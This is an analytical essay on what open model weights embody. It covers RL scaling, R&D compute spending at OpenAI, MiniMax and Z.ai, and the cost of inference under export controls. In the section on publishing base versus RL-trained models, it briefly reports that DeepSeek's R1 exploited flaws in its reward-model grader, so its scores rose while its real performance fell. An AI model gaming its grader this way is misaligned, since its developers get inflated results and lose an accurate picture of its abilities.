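R(C) is the pass rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

If B is 1, a run that uses ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain. Using ten times as much compute again, or a hundred times C_mid, raises that only to 99%. To test whether early results could predict later ones, Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and continued training to 100,000. The later results closely followed the curve.

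Khatri and colleagues tested several published RL recipes and found that they had different performance ceilings. Some recipes that looked better early on ended up lower. Other popular techniques, such as changing the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly a model reached its ceiling. Extra compute is therefore a poor substitute for a better recipe. A laboratory that downloads an RL-trained model gets the performance that the developer's recipe reached, even if the laboratory's own recipe would have levelled off lower.

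The amount of RL compute needed also depends heavily on the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that in the same study a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. Someone who downloads strong pretrained weights therefore saves RL compute as well as pretraining compute.

These curves describe a fixed model trained on a fixed set of problems. Any pass rate must level off at or below 100%, and the best recipe's levelled off at 61%. A developer who adds new kinds of task can start on a new curve, which may be why DeepSeek put so much work into making tasks for V3.2.

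### How much can a model learn from one grade?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025) that RL is an inherently inefficient way to learn. In pretraining, each token shows the model what came next. Ord estimates that a token provides at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model has learned to predict most text fairly well.

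An RL attempt graded pass or fail provides at most one bit of information, however long it is. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token attempt and 0.000001 bits per token for a million-token agent task. Ord concludes that RL provides between a thousand and a million times less information per unit of compute than pretraining.

A pass/fail grade carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, a pass is less surprising, and a grade carries about 0.47 bits on average. At 99%, the average is about 0.08 bits.

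R1-Zero's 5.3 million pass-or-fail grades contain at most 5.3 million bits of information, about two-thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, V3's pretraining text provided about 5.5 terabytes. Pretraining used much more compute, but it still provided about 60,000 times as much information per FLOP as RL. Yet RL raised the share of AIME problems the model solved from less than a sixth to more than three-quarters.

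Ord expects RL to produce great skill in the tasks developers train on and less improvement elsewhere. He accepts that the argument may be weaker than it first appears. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn rather than measurements of what it does learn. Graders can give partial credit, which provides more than one bit of information. A bit indicating whether a model's proof works may also be worth more than many bits about the exact wording of a forum comment.

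Ord's second paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, examines OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models. It finds that RL compute had to grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting the model think 100 times as much when it answers. Developers could make such increases only because they started with very little RL compute. An online version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that a gain like the one between successive GPT generations would need about a million times more RL compute.

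Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on RL scaling and that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. OpenAI's results also come from a handful of models that may differ in ways other than the amount of RL used to train them.

There is also a gap between Ord's two arguments. Even if RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining at every stage, each further tenfold increase could still bring as large a gain. The gains would shrink only if RL became less efficient as training went on. Longer attempts could make it less efficient, because the model generates more tokens for each grade.

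DeepSeek has found a way to limit how often it needs RL. When it merged V4's specialist models, the merged model wrote its own attempts, and the relevant specialist gave its probabilities for every possible next token at each point. This gives the model far more to learn from than one grade at the end of an attempt. DeepSeek still had to train the specialists by RL, but merging their skills took no further RL.

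### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

A model that solves many more problems after RL may have learned something new, or it may only have become more reliable at something it could already do. Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@K. They give the model K attempts at a problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt has a probability p of success, then:

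pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises its success rate on a single attempt from 1% to 70%, the model becomes much more reliable at finding a solution it could already find.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) concluded that RL-trained models mostly use lines of reasoning that the base model, meaning the pretrained model before RL, could already produce. As RL went on, the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed. Six popular RL methods gave similar results, and all fell well short of drawing out everything the base model could do. Training on a stronger model's outputs, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning.

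This conclusion is plausible because, under GRPO, the model gets no signal from a problem if all 16 attempts fail. RL can therefore only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally.

Other researchers disagree. ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, claims in its full title that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. A curriculum could overcome the lack of signal on problems a model always fails. If easier problems teach the model one part of a method, it may begin to solve the harder ones occasionally, and RL can then strengthen the reasoning that succeeded.

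*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that RL can do more than make models more reliable. It compares pass@K before and after RL on tasks that take several steps, including a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling through holes. The RL-trained models stayed ahead of their base models as K, the number of attempts, increased. This held for three RL methods and several kinds of model. If RL had only improved reliability, the base models should have caught up with more attempts.

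Most of these models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. One of the "base" models had already been trained on R1's outputs, so the comparison does not isolate what it learned from pretraining alone.

Both sides could be right about the tasks they studied. But over a long enough task, making a model more reliable amounts to giving it a new ability. Suppose an agent has to get 30 steps right in a row. If the base model gets each step right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, that rises to about 21% of attempts. The base model could in principle already do the task, but no laboratory would ever find that out by sampling.

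Whether RL adds new abilities affects what a set of weights embodies. If Yue and colleagues are right, nearly all of a model's abilities come from pretraining, RL mainly reduces the number of attempts a user needs, and pretraining FLOP is a fair measure of what a developer gives away by releasing the weights. If their critics are right, RL also gives a model abilities that its base model lacks, and the 6ND rule doesn't count the compute that produced them.

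Even on the first view, an RL-trained model can be much more useful. Someone who makes 256 attempts at a problem needs a way to pick out the right one. A program can do this if the task is to write code that passes a set of tests. A ministry that wants an analysis of a treaty has no such program, so a model that is right once in 256 attempts is useless to it.

### Publishing a base model or an RL-trained one

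Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at various stages of training and choose which to publish. DeepSeek published both the base checkpoint of V3 and the post-trained version. The OSAI Index, a database on the openness of AI models, lists both sets of weights but describes the post-training data as "not specified or documented".

A laboratory that obtains the base checkpoint gets the benefit of most of the training compute. Going from the published V3 base checkpoint to R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or about eight days on 750 H100s, while training V3 would take five months on the same chips. The eight-day estimate applies only if the laboratory knows the recipe and already has suitable problems and a way to grade the answers.

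Problems and graders can be harder to obtain than chips. For V3.2, DeepSeek wrote 85,000 complex prompts and built more than 1,800 environments, simulated settings where a model can use tools and see the results. Its system for V4 can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, each a sealed-off space on a computer where the model can run commands without doing damage elsewhere.

Grading is also easy to get wrong. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it graded R1's answers with a second model trained on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers. R1 learned to exploit the grader's flaws, so its scores rose while its performance at competitive programming fell. DeepSeek limited this kind of grading to the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage.

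A laboratory that downloads only the base checkpoint has to do all this work itself. If it downloads the RL-trained model instead, it can use the resulting skills immediately, but it doesn't get the environments, the graders or the rollouts (the model's attempts at the tasks). The rollouts took up much of the computing time, but the weights hold only what the model learned from them. The laboratory can't tell from the weights which tasks produced the skills, or put its own next model through the same training.

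V4 is a partial exception. For tasks whose answers a program cannot check, DeepSeek had the model itself grade attempts against written criteria, and used RL to train both its grading and its answers. The published weights may retain some of that grading skill, in which case another laboratory could use V4 to grade its own models' work. The laboratory would still have to write the criteria and build the environments.

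## How much of a model's value comes from experiments, data and know-how?

The estimates so far count only the training runs that ended in a released model. Developers also run internal experiments, gather data, and employ people to decide what to try next. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute for research and development (R&D) went to final training runs. Most of the computation behind a model may therefore have gone into working out how to make it, and someone who downloads the weights gets only the end result.

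### OpenAI's compute budget in 2024

OpenAI rented nearly all its chips in 2024, so its cloud bills are a fair record of its compute. Epoch AI took the totals from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors that September. The totals were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI had spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch guessed that the period was two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then combined research with training, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two, and got $5 billion for R&D compute.

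To allow for the delay between training and release, Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from April 2024 to March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Using satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and other evidence, Epoch estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million, which is most of the roughly $500 million Epoch estimates for all the final runs. For the other models, Epoch estimated FLOP and converted them to dollars. Some of these estimates are very loose. The one for Sora Turbo, a video model, ranges from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

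Epoch's exact figure for final runs' share of R&D spending, 9.6%, depends a good deal on the guess about accounting. If the $1 billion was the whole research bill, the share rises to 12%. If OpenAI spread the bill over three years, it falls to 8%. But final runs would have had to cost $2.5 billion to make up even half the R&D total, and the top of all three ranges for GPT-4.5 gives only $1.2 billion.

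The totals include projections for the last quarter of the year, and Epoch got them second-hand. But a similar estimate has since proved fairly accurate. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate the 2025 spending of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its figures for compute add up to $6.8 billion. The compute total in Anthropic's prospectus is $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

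### Smaller budgets, similar shares

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both publish most of their models, so Epoch AI could estimate the cost of their final training runs too.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
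|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Most of the other compute goes to experiments, synthetic data (training data written by a model) and models that the company never releases. Developers test changes on small models and then on larger ones, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. OpenAI's ratio leaves room for more than 900 experiments per final run, each using 1% of the final run's compute.

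The conversion from FLOP to dollars is another source of error. Epoch divides a run's FLOP by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplies by the price of a chip-hour. It assumes that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3. On those assumptions, DeepSeek-V3 could have cost $4 million to $18 million to train. DeepSeek's own figure is $5.6 million. The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, and Epoch assumes it uses 5% to 20% of top speed in one part of the analysis and 1% to 10% in another.

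MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run might have cost $5 million or $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, close to the other two companies' shares. That figure is probably too low, because Epoch could not remove the experiments behind those models from MiniMax's total.

All of these figures are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during research, with gaps between runs and after failed jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than one spent on final runs. If OpenAI's experiments kept its chips half as busy as its final runs did, the final runs would account for about 17.5% of its R&D FLOP.

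Experiments greatly increase the time a small cluster needs to develop a model. On 750 H100s, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 would take about five months. A laboratory that divided its compute between experiments and final training runs as MiniMax did would need nearly two years to reach the same point, and one that divided it as OpenAI did would need more than four. A laboratory that copied a published design could finish sooner because it could skip many of the experiments.

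Epoch expects followers in general to spend a larger share on final runs because they can learn what works from papers, rumours and the behaviour of leading models, or from the news that something is possible. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not. Estimates for three companies, with wide error bars, are not enough evidence to settle it.

The 2026 disclosures cover larger sums but give less detail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion (66%) of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The share was about 50% a year earlier. Anthropic does not say how much of this spending went to final training runs. Its compute bill then grew to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading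 AI companies*.

The 2024 share may no longer hold for OpenAI either. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's budget was growing quickly. By 2026 the company had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly triple the 2025 figure according to Epoch AI.

### People and data

R&D staff are a large expense alongside compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) broke down the full development cost of several leading models, including experiments, with the price of hardware spread over its useful life. Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the cost, R&D staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The staff portion fell to 19–33% when equity was excluded. A good part of the staff cost therefore depended on the companies' valuations, which can double without any improvement in their models.

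Staff made up a smaller share of spending at the two Chinese companies. According to figures Epoch AI compiled from their filings for parts of 2025, R&D compute accounted for 45% of MiniMax's expenses and 59% of Z.ai's, while staff of all kinds accounted for 15% and 23%.

These breakdowns have no line for data. Developers collect text from the web, license text from publishers, and pay specialists such as doctors and programmers to write tasks, along with the answers or grading criteria. For RL, they build environments or buy them from other firms. They also use existing models to produce synthetic data.

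Developers seldom disclose what they pay for data, but the Chinese filings provide an upper limit. Excluding compute and staff, MiniMax's expenses were $86 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai's were $48 million in the first half of the year. These amounts include anything the two companies paid outside suppliers for data, along with marketing, rent and all other expenses. Both companies spent far more than these amounts on R&D compute.

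Taking text without permission can be expensive. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a fifth of its compute bill for the year, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The payment settled a claim over past copying, so it is a poor guide to what licences for the same books would have cost.

Tasks written by experts can cost as much as a training run. DeepSeek made 85,000 complex prompts for V3.2. At $100 per prompt, paying experts to write that many would cost $8.5 million, about 1.5 times what DeepSeek spent on the V3 run. Synthetic data is cheaper and partly substitutes compute for expert work. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of V3's size takes about 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of what V3's pretraining took, though the share of chip-hours would be higher because generation uses chips less efficiently. The developer still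 has to run more experiments to find out which synthetic text improves the next model.

### What comes with the file

People who download a model benefit from all this spending if they only want to use that model. To make another one, they need things the file does not contain. A good technical report supplies some of them.

| | The weights and the files needed to run them | A good technical report |
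|---|---|---|
| Finished behaviour | Yes | Test scores and examples |
| Architecture | Yes, in full | Yes, often with reasons |
| Training settings | No | Often, in part |
| Training data | Passages the model has memorised | Quantity and general type |
| RL tasks and graders | No | Numbers and a few examples |
| Training code | No | An outline of the methods |
| Failed experiments | No | A few |
| Skill at running a large cluster | No | Some lessons |

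A developer that releases a model's weights also has to reveal its architecture, because the software that runs the model needs the size of every table of weights and the order in which to use them. Anyone can therefore see that DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 61 layers and sends each token to six of 384 experts. They can't see how many other arrangements DeepSeek tried, or whether a model with half as many experts would have done just as well, but they can copy a design that works. If a developer tests twenty changes and keeps two, a competitor can copy those two without paying for any of the tests.

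DeepSeek discloses more than other developers, and its reports fill many of the gaps. They give the number of tokens, the RL algorithm, the number of attempts per question and the length of the run. The V4 report describes the jumps in training error and how DeepSeek fixed them. The first version of the R1 report had a section on two unsuccessful attempts: grading each step of the model's reasoning, and using a search method similar to that of programs that play Go. That could save another laboratory months. But DeepSeek did not publish the training text or the RL environments, and the two failures are a small sample of what its engineers must have tried.

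A paper can also embody compute. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on their RL experiments, and anyone can read the results in an afternoon. If publishing weights undermines chip controls by giving away the results of computation, so does publishing methods, which also apply to future models. China's draft export rules cover training methods and code, perhaps for a similar reason.

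Some know-how can't be conveyed in a report. When the training error jumps midway through a run on thousands of chips, engineers have to decide whether the cause is bad data, a faulty chip or a setting that was wrong from the start, while the cluster costs thousands of dollars an hour. They learn this skill mostly by doing it, and they take it with them when they change jobs.

### Why the shares add up to more than one

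Compute, data and know-how are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the others. No single share of a model's value can therefore be attributed to pretraining compute and treated as what publication gives away.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. Suppose a model's usefulness is:

usefulness = 100 × C^0.5 × D^0.3 × K^0.4

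C, D and K are compute, data and know-how, each as a fraction of what the developer had, so the developer's model scores 100. The exponents are invented. Suppose anyone can get 1% of each input without the developer's help, by renting a few chips, collecting free text and reading textbooks.

With 1% of the compute but all of the data and know-how, usefulness falls by 90%, to 10. With only the know-how cut to 1%, it falls by 84%, to 16, and with only the data cut to 1%, it falls by 75%, to 25. If we treat each loss as that input's share of the value, the shares add up to 249%. The total exceeds 100% because the inputs multiply one another. Most of the usefulness depends on all three, so cutting any one of them this far removes it, and the sum counts it three times.

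Adding the inputs one at a time doesn't settle how much each contributes, because the answer depends on the order. A developer with 1% of each input has a model that scores 0.4. Adding the rest of the compute first raises the score to 4, so compute seems to contribute less than 4 points, but if it is added last, the score rises from 10 to 100 and compute seems to contribute 90. Game theorists sometimes average the contributions over every possible order, a method called the Shapley value. Here it gives about 37 points to compute, 34 to know-how and 29 to data, which together account for the increase from 0.4 to 100. However, no laboratory ever has to base a decision on such an average.

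Spending shares can't replace the missing exponents either. In this kind of formula, a company that can buy as much of every input as it likes gets the most from its budget by spending on each in proportion to its exponent. But a Chinese laboratory can't buy all the chips it wants, and every laboratory gets part of its know-how free from other people's papers, so spending on either input is a poor guide to how much a laboratory's models depend on it.

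### What would a tenfold cut cost?

A better question is how much capability a developer would lose if it had a tenth as much of one input and the same amount of the others. In the example, a tenfold cut in compute reduces usefulness by 68%, a tenfold cut in know-how by 60%, and a tenfold cut in data by 50%. These figures also add up to more than 100%, which is not a problem because each describes a separate cut. This question also fits policy better, because export controls reduce an input and almost never remove it.

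On Khatri and colleagues' RL curve, the loss from a cut in compute depends on how much compute the developer had to begin with. C_mid is the amount of compute that produces half the possible gain. With B equal to 1, a developer using a hundred times C_mid gets 99% of the possible gain. A tenfold cut in compute lowers that to 91%, and another tenfold cut lowers it to 50%.

How much compute matters also depends on the task. V4-Flash used about a quarter of V4-Pro's pretraining compute and did as well at reading comprehension, but much worse on factual questions.

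DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute, but DeepSeek also used a different design and trained its model later. The comparison therefore shows how much compute better know-how can replace. It doesn't show that DeepSeek could have done as well with a tenth of its own chips.

Nobody has run such a test on a whole laboratory. The effect of cutting experiments would be especially hard to measure, because the cut would do little harm to the model already in training and would mostly harm later ones. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI discuss the related question of whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. They call the data and assumptions in that debate "shakier than most people realize".

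### Compute or talent?

People who regard compute as the scarce input, such as David Feith, can cite AI companies' spending. Anthropic was spending billions of dollars a quarter on compute and still described itself in its prospectus, quoted by Tom's Hardware, as working in a "compute-constrained environment". Know-how also takes compute to produce. If Epoch's estimate is right, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute outside its final training runs, and much of what its researchers know came from the results. On this view, a country short of chips will eventually lack know-how too.

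The case for talent rests on what developers did with the chips they had. Meta used eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek to train a model that was no better. More compute would not have made up for the weaker RL recipes that Khatri and colleagues tested. MiniMax and Z.ai each had less than a twentieth of OpenAI's R&D compute budget and still produced competitive open models.

These examples show that compute isn't enough, but they are weaker evidence that talent is scarcer than compute, because ideas spread more easily than chips. Meta's engineers could read about DeepSeek's methods as soon as DeepSeek published them, but DeepSeek's engineers had no similarly easy way to get a cluster like Meta's. MiniMax and Z.ai may have done well with small budgets partly because other companies had already paid for the experiments. Talent would be the scarcer input if the most important methods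 stayed secret, and the leading closed developers now publish much less than they used to.

The scarcer input depends on the recipient. In the example, a laboratory with all the data and know-how but a tenth of the compute scores 32, and more chips would triple that. DeepSeek is probably in a similar position. It has published methods that others use, and it attributes open models' weakness on difficult tasks partly to too little post-training compute. An institute with 1% of everything scores 0.4, and access to the developer's entire cluster would raise that only to 4. A published model immediately gives the institute the full 100, though it would still score 0.4 if it trained the next model itself.

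## What can a recipient with few chips do with the weights?

The institute gets the full benefit of a published model only if it can run the model, which also takes chips. The third premise of the embodied-compute argument is that whoever holds the weights gets most of the benefit of the training run. Whether that is true therefore depends on how many chips inference needs.

Inference requires memory and computation. The chips have to hold every weight in memory, and they perform about 2 FLOP per active weight for each token. A mixture-of-experts model has many more weights than it uses for any one token, but the chips still have to hold the unused experts because the next token may need them. Such a model therefore needs a lot of memory and fairly little computation.

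Mistral lists Mistral Large 4, for example, at 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company published the weights on 29 October 2026, and the model uses 4 of its 128 experts at each step, plus one that is always on.

### Holding the model

At 8 bits, each weight takes one byte, so the weights alone take up 1.05 terabytes. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from a company that makes compressed versions of open models, gives the file size as 1.1 terabytes and recommends 1.2 terabytes of total memory. The extra memory holds the software and the stored results of each conversation.

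An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so fourteen can hold the file and fifteen reach the total memory Unsloth recommends. H100s usually come eight to a server, so the practical minimum is two servers, or 16 chips. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $280,000 a year. The remote access rule lets a Chinese company rent about 47 times as many chips without its supplier needing a licence.

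Quantization, which rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits, lets the model fit on less hardware. At 4 bits, Unsloth's recommended total memory falls to 630 gigabytes. One server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves almost no room for conversations. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips to run its own 4-bit version.

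Even a desktop computer can run the model if it is compressed heavily enough. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that the model-sharing company Hugging Face ran it on a single Apple machine with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. That is fast enough to read along with, but a reasoning model can use 12,000 tokens on a hard mathematics problem, as DeepSeek's R1 did, which would take this machine about 13 minutes.

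It isn't clear how much heavy compression reduces a model's quality. Unsloth says its 2-bit version retains 95% of the original's "top-1 accuracy" and its 1-bit version 91%. This measure is based on the model's first choice for each token. The figures come from Unsloth's own tests, and Lautier wrote that no public measurements existed. Small errors on single tokens could also build up over a long task.

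### Serving many people at once

The number of people 750 H100s could serve depends partly on the chips' speed and the computation needed per token. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed, and each token takes about 98 billion operations.

750 × 1,980 trillion ÷ 98 billion ≈ 15 million tokens a second

No real service gets near this ceiling, for the same reason that RL generation wastes arithmetic. Operators reduce the waste by batching, or processing many conversations together. Mistral Large 4 sends each token to 4 of 128 experts, so about 9,600 conversations would have to run at once for the average expert to receive the 300 tokens that keep an H100 busy.

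Large operators get closer to this with expert parallelism, which Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes. Each chip holds a few of the experts and receives all the tokens meant for them, from every conversation on the cluster. According to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a translation of DeepSeek's own account, this makes the batches bigger and gives each chip fewer weights to fetch, but the chips have to send more data between servers. A recipient with two servers can't do much of this, so it gets fewer tokens out of each chip in addition to having fewer chips.

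DeepSeek published figures for its live service in early 2025. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, each server of eight H800s produced 14,800 output tokens a second while generating. This figure alone would overstate what a cluster can do, because other servers were processing users' input. The daily totals in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) cover both kinds of server. In 24 hours the service processed 608 billion input tokens, more than half of them cached from earlier requests, and generated 168 billion output tokens. It used about 227 servers on average, so it generated roughly 1,070 tokens a second per chip.

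DeepSeek's model had 37 billion active parameters. If the rate is inversely proportional to active parameters, Mistral Large 4 would produce about 810 tokens a second per chip, and 750 chips would produce about 600,000 tokens a second. That is 4% of the ceiling, or about 10% if we also count the input tokens the chips processed.

The estimate may be a little low for H100s, which have faster links than the H800. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per server on 96 H100s, about 50% more than DeepSeek's generating servers. But that test used fixed-length inputs, and live traffic is less uniform.

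DeepSeek's users each received 20 to 22 tokens a second. At that speed, 600,000 tokens a second is enough for about 29,000 simultaneous conversations or continuously running agents. Because people spend most of their time reading and typing, the cluster can serve about 870,000 people if each gets twenty answers of 1,000 tokens over an eight-hour day.

Coding agents need far more compute. The chart Mistral published with the weights plots average tokens per task on a scale that goes up to 20 million. Many of these tokens are probably text that the agent rereads at each step, which takes less compute to process than new text. At 10 million tokens per task and DeepSeek's mix of new, stored and generated tokens, the 750 chips would finish about 24,000 tasks a day.

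Two servers can produce less than a third as many tokens per chip as the large cluster. After loading the weights, they have about 180 gigabytes of memory left for conversations. If each conversation needs a gigabyte, they can run 180 at once, which comes to about 3,800 tokens a second at DeepSeek's speed per conversation. Memory speed would not prevent this, because the chips would have to read nearly all the weights for each round of tokens and could do so up to 49 times a second.

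### Getting more out of the same file

The comparison so far assumes everyone uses the model in the same way. But a user can use more compute on each task by letting the model reason for longer, by sampling many attempts and choosing the best, or by letting an agent keep working after its first attempt fails. Researchers call this test-time compute. *Beyond Training* says it adds capability at a cost "sometimes comparable to a small training run".

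 Compute policy, as *Beyond Training* (2026) also points out, has so far been mostly about training.

The effect can be very large. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind built in 2017, chose its moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, notes that the finished program was rated 5,185 with this search and 3,055 without it. The lower rating is about the level of a human professional. On the usual formula for such ratings, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it, although both used the same weights.

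Language models also gain from more inference compute, though less dramatically. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME problem many times and took the most common answer, the model's score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. Ord cites a chart on which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model and was still improving. If a program can check the answers, a laboratory that can run 256 attempts at every problem gets far more from the weights than one that can run a single attempt.

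The cost per task rises accordingly. Suppose a coding agent uses 10 million tokens, of which 9 million are stored input, 900,000 new input and 100,000 output. At Mistral's list prices, the task costs about $1.45, while a 1,000-token chat answer costs about $0.002.

Using more tokens doesn't always give a better result. Mistral says its model matched the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on a coding index with 47% fewer tokens per task. It also says three weeks of extra reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, from 28% to 41% while cutting output tokens by 30%.

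Ord gives a rough exchange rate between the two ways of spending compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ten times as much inference per task is worth about five times as much pretraining, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. This estimate comes from studies in which a tenfold increase in inference was worth between about three and ten times as much pretraining.

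DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has the same number of active parameters as Mistral Large 4, took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about fifty times higher. On Ord's rule, closing that gap through inference alone would take about 280 times as much compute per task, so a cluster that could run 29,000 ordinary conversations could run only about a hundred.

This multiplier is only illustrative, and could be as low as 50 or as high as 2,700 depending on where the true exchange rate falls in the range. Ord also warns that many methods stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute, and that the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers. Extra reasoning also won't let V4-Flash recall facts it never learned.

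### The deployment argument

Ord concludes that open weights will matter less if developers improve their models mostly by having them use more compute at deployment. Open weights include whatever ability the developer gained through pretraining, but users who want the same ability from longer thinking must supply the extra compute on every task. He makes a similar point about theft, arguing that someone who stole a model and used it on the scale of a leading service would spend much more on running it than they had saved by stealing it.

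DeepSeek's own figures support him. Its service used about 43,500 chip-hours a day, so every 64 days it used as many as training V3 had. If another company had copied V3 and run an equally large service for a year, copying the model would have saved it only about 15% of the chip-hours needed for training and serving.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, made the case for chip controls on similar grounds in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. He did not expect the controls to stop China from training models that needed around 20,000 chips. He suggested that it might matter more whether China had enough compute for large numbers of people to use them. A model that takes ten seconds to answer instead of one keeps the chips from other users for ten times as long. Jordan Schneider, his interviewer, concluded that inference scaling strengthened the case for export controls,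 and Heim agreed.

Heim was careful about the evidence, though. He left his own question open, saying that the answer "remains to be seen".

Ord's conclusion depends on where developers use their compute. They can also use inference during training, for example by having a model reason at length and then training a new version to give the same answers without the long reasoning. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero by repeating a process like this. The developer does the long reasoning once, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits. Mistral's three weeks of RL had the same kind of effect on a smaller scale, since the published model does better on Terminal-Bench with fewer tokens.

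The argument is also weaker for someone who has only a few important tasks. Ord notes that a person with a single question could have a model generate trillions of tokens before the cost rivalled that of training. The two-server recipient produces about 330 million tokens a day, enough for 27,000 attempts of 12,000 tokens each at one problem. That may be plenty for an intelligence agency looking for a flaw in one widely used program, because software can test whether an attack works. According to news.at, Mistral accepts that its model could make real attacks easier. The company reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but people who hold the weights can retrain it to refuse fewer.

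### Chips that suit inference

TPP measures arithmetic speed, which often isn't what limits inference. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, tests how many tokens different chips can process with DeepSeek-R1 when each user receives 50 tokens a second. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens a second per chip, counting both input and output, while *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982. The two chips have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of faster memory.

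Much of the thirteenfold difference is probably due to memory. R1 takes about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits, so it fits on one server of eight H200s but not on one of eight H100s. The tests also used somewhat different software. At the highest rates SemiAnalysis measured, where each user generally waits longer, the H200 was only about twice as fast. Even so, the H200 sales that the president approved in December 2025 gave Chinese companies more serving capacity than one would expect from the TPP figures.

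The H20 is an even clearer case because it has so little arithmetic for its memory speed. It needs only about 37 tokens per fetched weight to use its full arithmetic capacity, compared with 300 for the H100. That capacity limits it to about 3,000 tokens a second on Mistral Large 4. DeepSeek's generating servers, adjusted for the larger model, would generate about 1,400 per H800. In theory, an H20 could therefore match an H800 at generating text, although it would be much slower at reading long documents. Because the remote access rule counts only arithmetic, a company that rented H20s instead of H100s could generate several times as much text without crossing the threshold.

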